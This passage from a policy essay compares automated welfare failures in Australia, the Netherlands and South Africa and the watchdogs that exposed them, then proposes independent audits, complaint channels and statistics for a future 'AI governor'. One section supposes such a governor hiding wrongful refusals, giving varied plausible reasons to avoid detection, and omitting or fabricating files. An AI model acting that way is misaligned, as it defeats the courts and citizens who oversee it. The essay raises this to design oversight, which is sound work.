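None of the headline figures showed the harm, and it appeared as success in the savings figures. Less prominent figures did show signs of it. Of the 545 Australian tribunal decisions, 79 per cent went against averaging. Losing that often on the same point is good reason for an agency to stop and check, but it doesn't mean that 79 per cent of all debts were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. In South Africa, the warning sign was the gap between how many people qualified and how many applied.

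In all three countries, somebody working in or with the government had also described a serious problem well before the government's public defeat, about five years before in Australia and more than three in the Netherlands and South Africa. Pressure from people the agency didn't employ, and their power to obtain documents, finally made the difference.

No single kind of watchdog was reliable. The Dutch ombudsman helped expose the scandal, but *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Australian inquiry made damning comments about the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. Australian tribunals rejected averaging while the highest Dutch administrative court was still approving the recoveries. Because there were several independent routes, one could succeed where another failed. Another fault at the Australian benefits agency, in how it apportioned income between periods, emerged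 in a similar way. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a senator raised it in October 2020, *The Guardian* reported on it, and two tribunal decisions followed.

The comparison also leaves out harms that never reached a court or a newspaper, so it can't show how often such safeguards work.

### When tests and records help

Some agencies have found bias before it did much damage. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and tested it for bias before using it. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The city adjusted the training data and ran a pilot on real applications. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it in 2023. The pilot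 result is a reason not to rely on a single test before launch.

An internal test is less useful if the agency keeps the result to itself. In February 2024 Britain's welfare department found that a model it used to flag possible fraud in claims for benefit advances selected some groups more often than others. The public learned of this that December, after campaigners obtained the analysis under freedom of information law.

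Automation may also make unfair treatment easier to prove. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that it is hard to know why a human official refused somebody, because the official may hide the reason or be unaware of it. An investigator can examine an algorithm's data and objective, and run it again with one fact changed, if the law requires the agency to keep the records. An auditor could have tested Robodebt's formula on two people with the same yearly income, one with steady work and one with work like Mia's, and seen that it produced a false debt for the second.

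Robodebt supports this argument in another way. Once the government stopped defending the method, it could use its records to identify and refund the people affected. That would have been impossible if hundreds of officials had each misjudged people's incomes in their own way. But the records had existed all along, and they helped only after outsiders forced the government to act. Records of decisions also can't include the South Africans who never managed to apply.

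### What a more capable governor would change

An AI governor could avoid the errors in these systems fairly easily. It could ask Mia's employers when she had worked, or ask an applicant what a deposit was for. It could compare how many people probably qualify in each district with how many apply, and send somebody to the districts where few of those who qualify apply. No agency has enough staff to do this for millions of people, so a governor that tried to find neglected people could do far better than these agencies did.

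An AI governor could still have the same incentives. If it earns credit for money saved or fraud detected, it has a reason not to look for people it has wrongly refused. A more capable governor may also be harder to catch. Robodebt made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, so a single test case could discredit the whole method. If a governor gave each person a different, plausible reason for refusal, a court would have no shared error to find.

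The early warnings in these cases also depended on people, such as the government lawyers who wrote down their doubts. An AI governor would employ fewer such people. It would hold the files that a court or inquiry asked for, and could leave out damaging files or fabricate new ones. Investigators would then depend on evidence it didn't control, such as payslips, bank statements and letters people had kept at home.

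### Checks that would have found the harm sooner

The cheapest safeguard is for an outside body to investigate cases drawn at random. It should draw them from the people the system refused, billed or left waiting, because errors are far more concentrated among them than in the whole population. If a third of Robodebt's bills had been wrong, ten random files would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one wrong bill. According to the South African report of 2021, false rejections might have accounted for almost all refusals at the time, in which case a handful of files would have been enough. Rarer harms require much larger samples, as the rule of three shows.

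The reviewers, not the governor, have to choose the cases, and they need to talk to the people concerned. A reviewer who read only Mia's file would find a yearly income that matched the tax records and correct arithmetic, but her payslips would show the error. The Australian royal commission recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, and wanted agencies to make the rules behind those decisions available to independent experts. Reviewers should also visit some households that have never applied for anything, since a sample of decisions can't include them.

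Complaints can reveal harms that reviewers didn't think to look for, but only if people can make them. The South African court ordered the government to accept applications at the agency's offices as well as online, and to allow new evidence on appeal. The Australian commission called for more face-to-face help and suggested a telephone line for groups that assist claimants. An AI governor would also need offices that people can visit, with staff who don't report to it, because people it wrongly cuts off may have no other way to report the mistake. Districts that send no complaints should be visited too, since their residents might be content or might have no working phones.

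Finally, a body independent of the governor has to keep the statistics. It needs its own budget, its own lists of people and the right to publish without permission. Its most useful figure may be how many people *should* be receiving a benefit, whether or not they have applied, because South Africa's shortfall is invisible without it. The body also needs its own definition of need, because a governor that alone defined poverty could reduce the official number of poor people by changing the definition. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes a study of Peru's system for targeting welfare, which argues that such systems can change whom a government regards as deserving help.

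The same body could follow a fixed cohort and link its members' records to those of the courts, hospitals and child protection services. In 2021 Statistics Netherlands matched the list of childcare benefit victims with child protection records and counted 1,115 children placed outside their homes between 2015 and 2020. It could do this only after someone else had identified the victims. The count doesn't show that the debts caused the placements, which would take a comparison with similar families.
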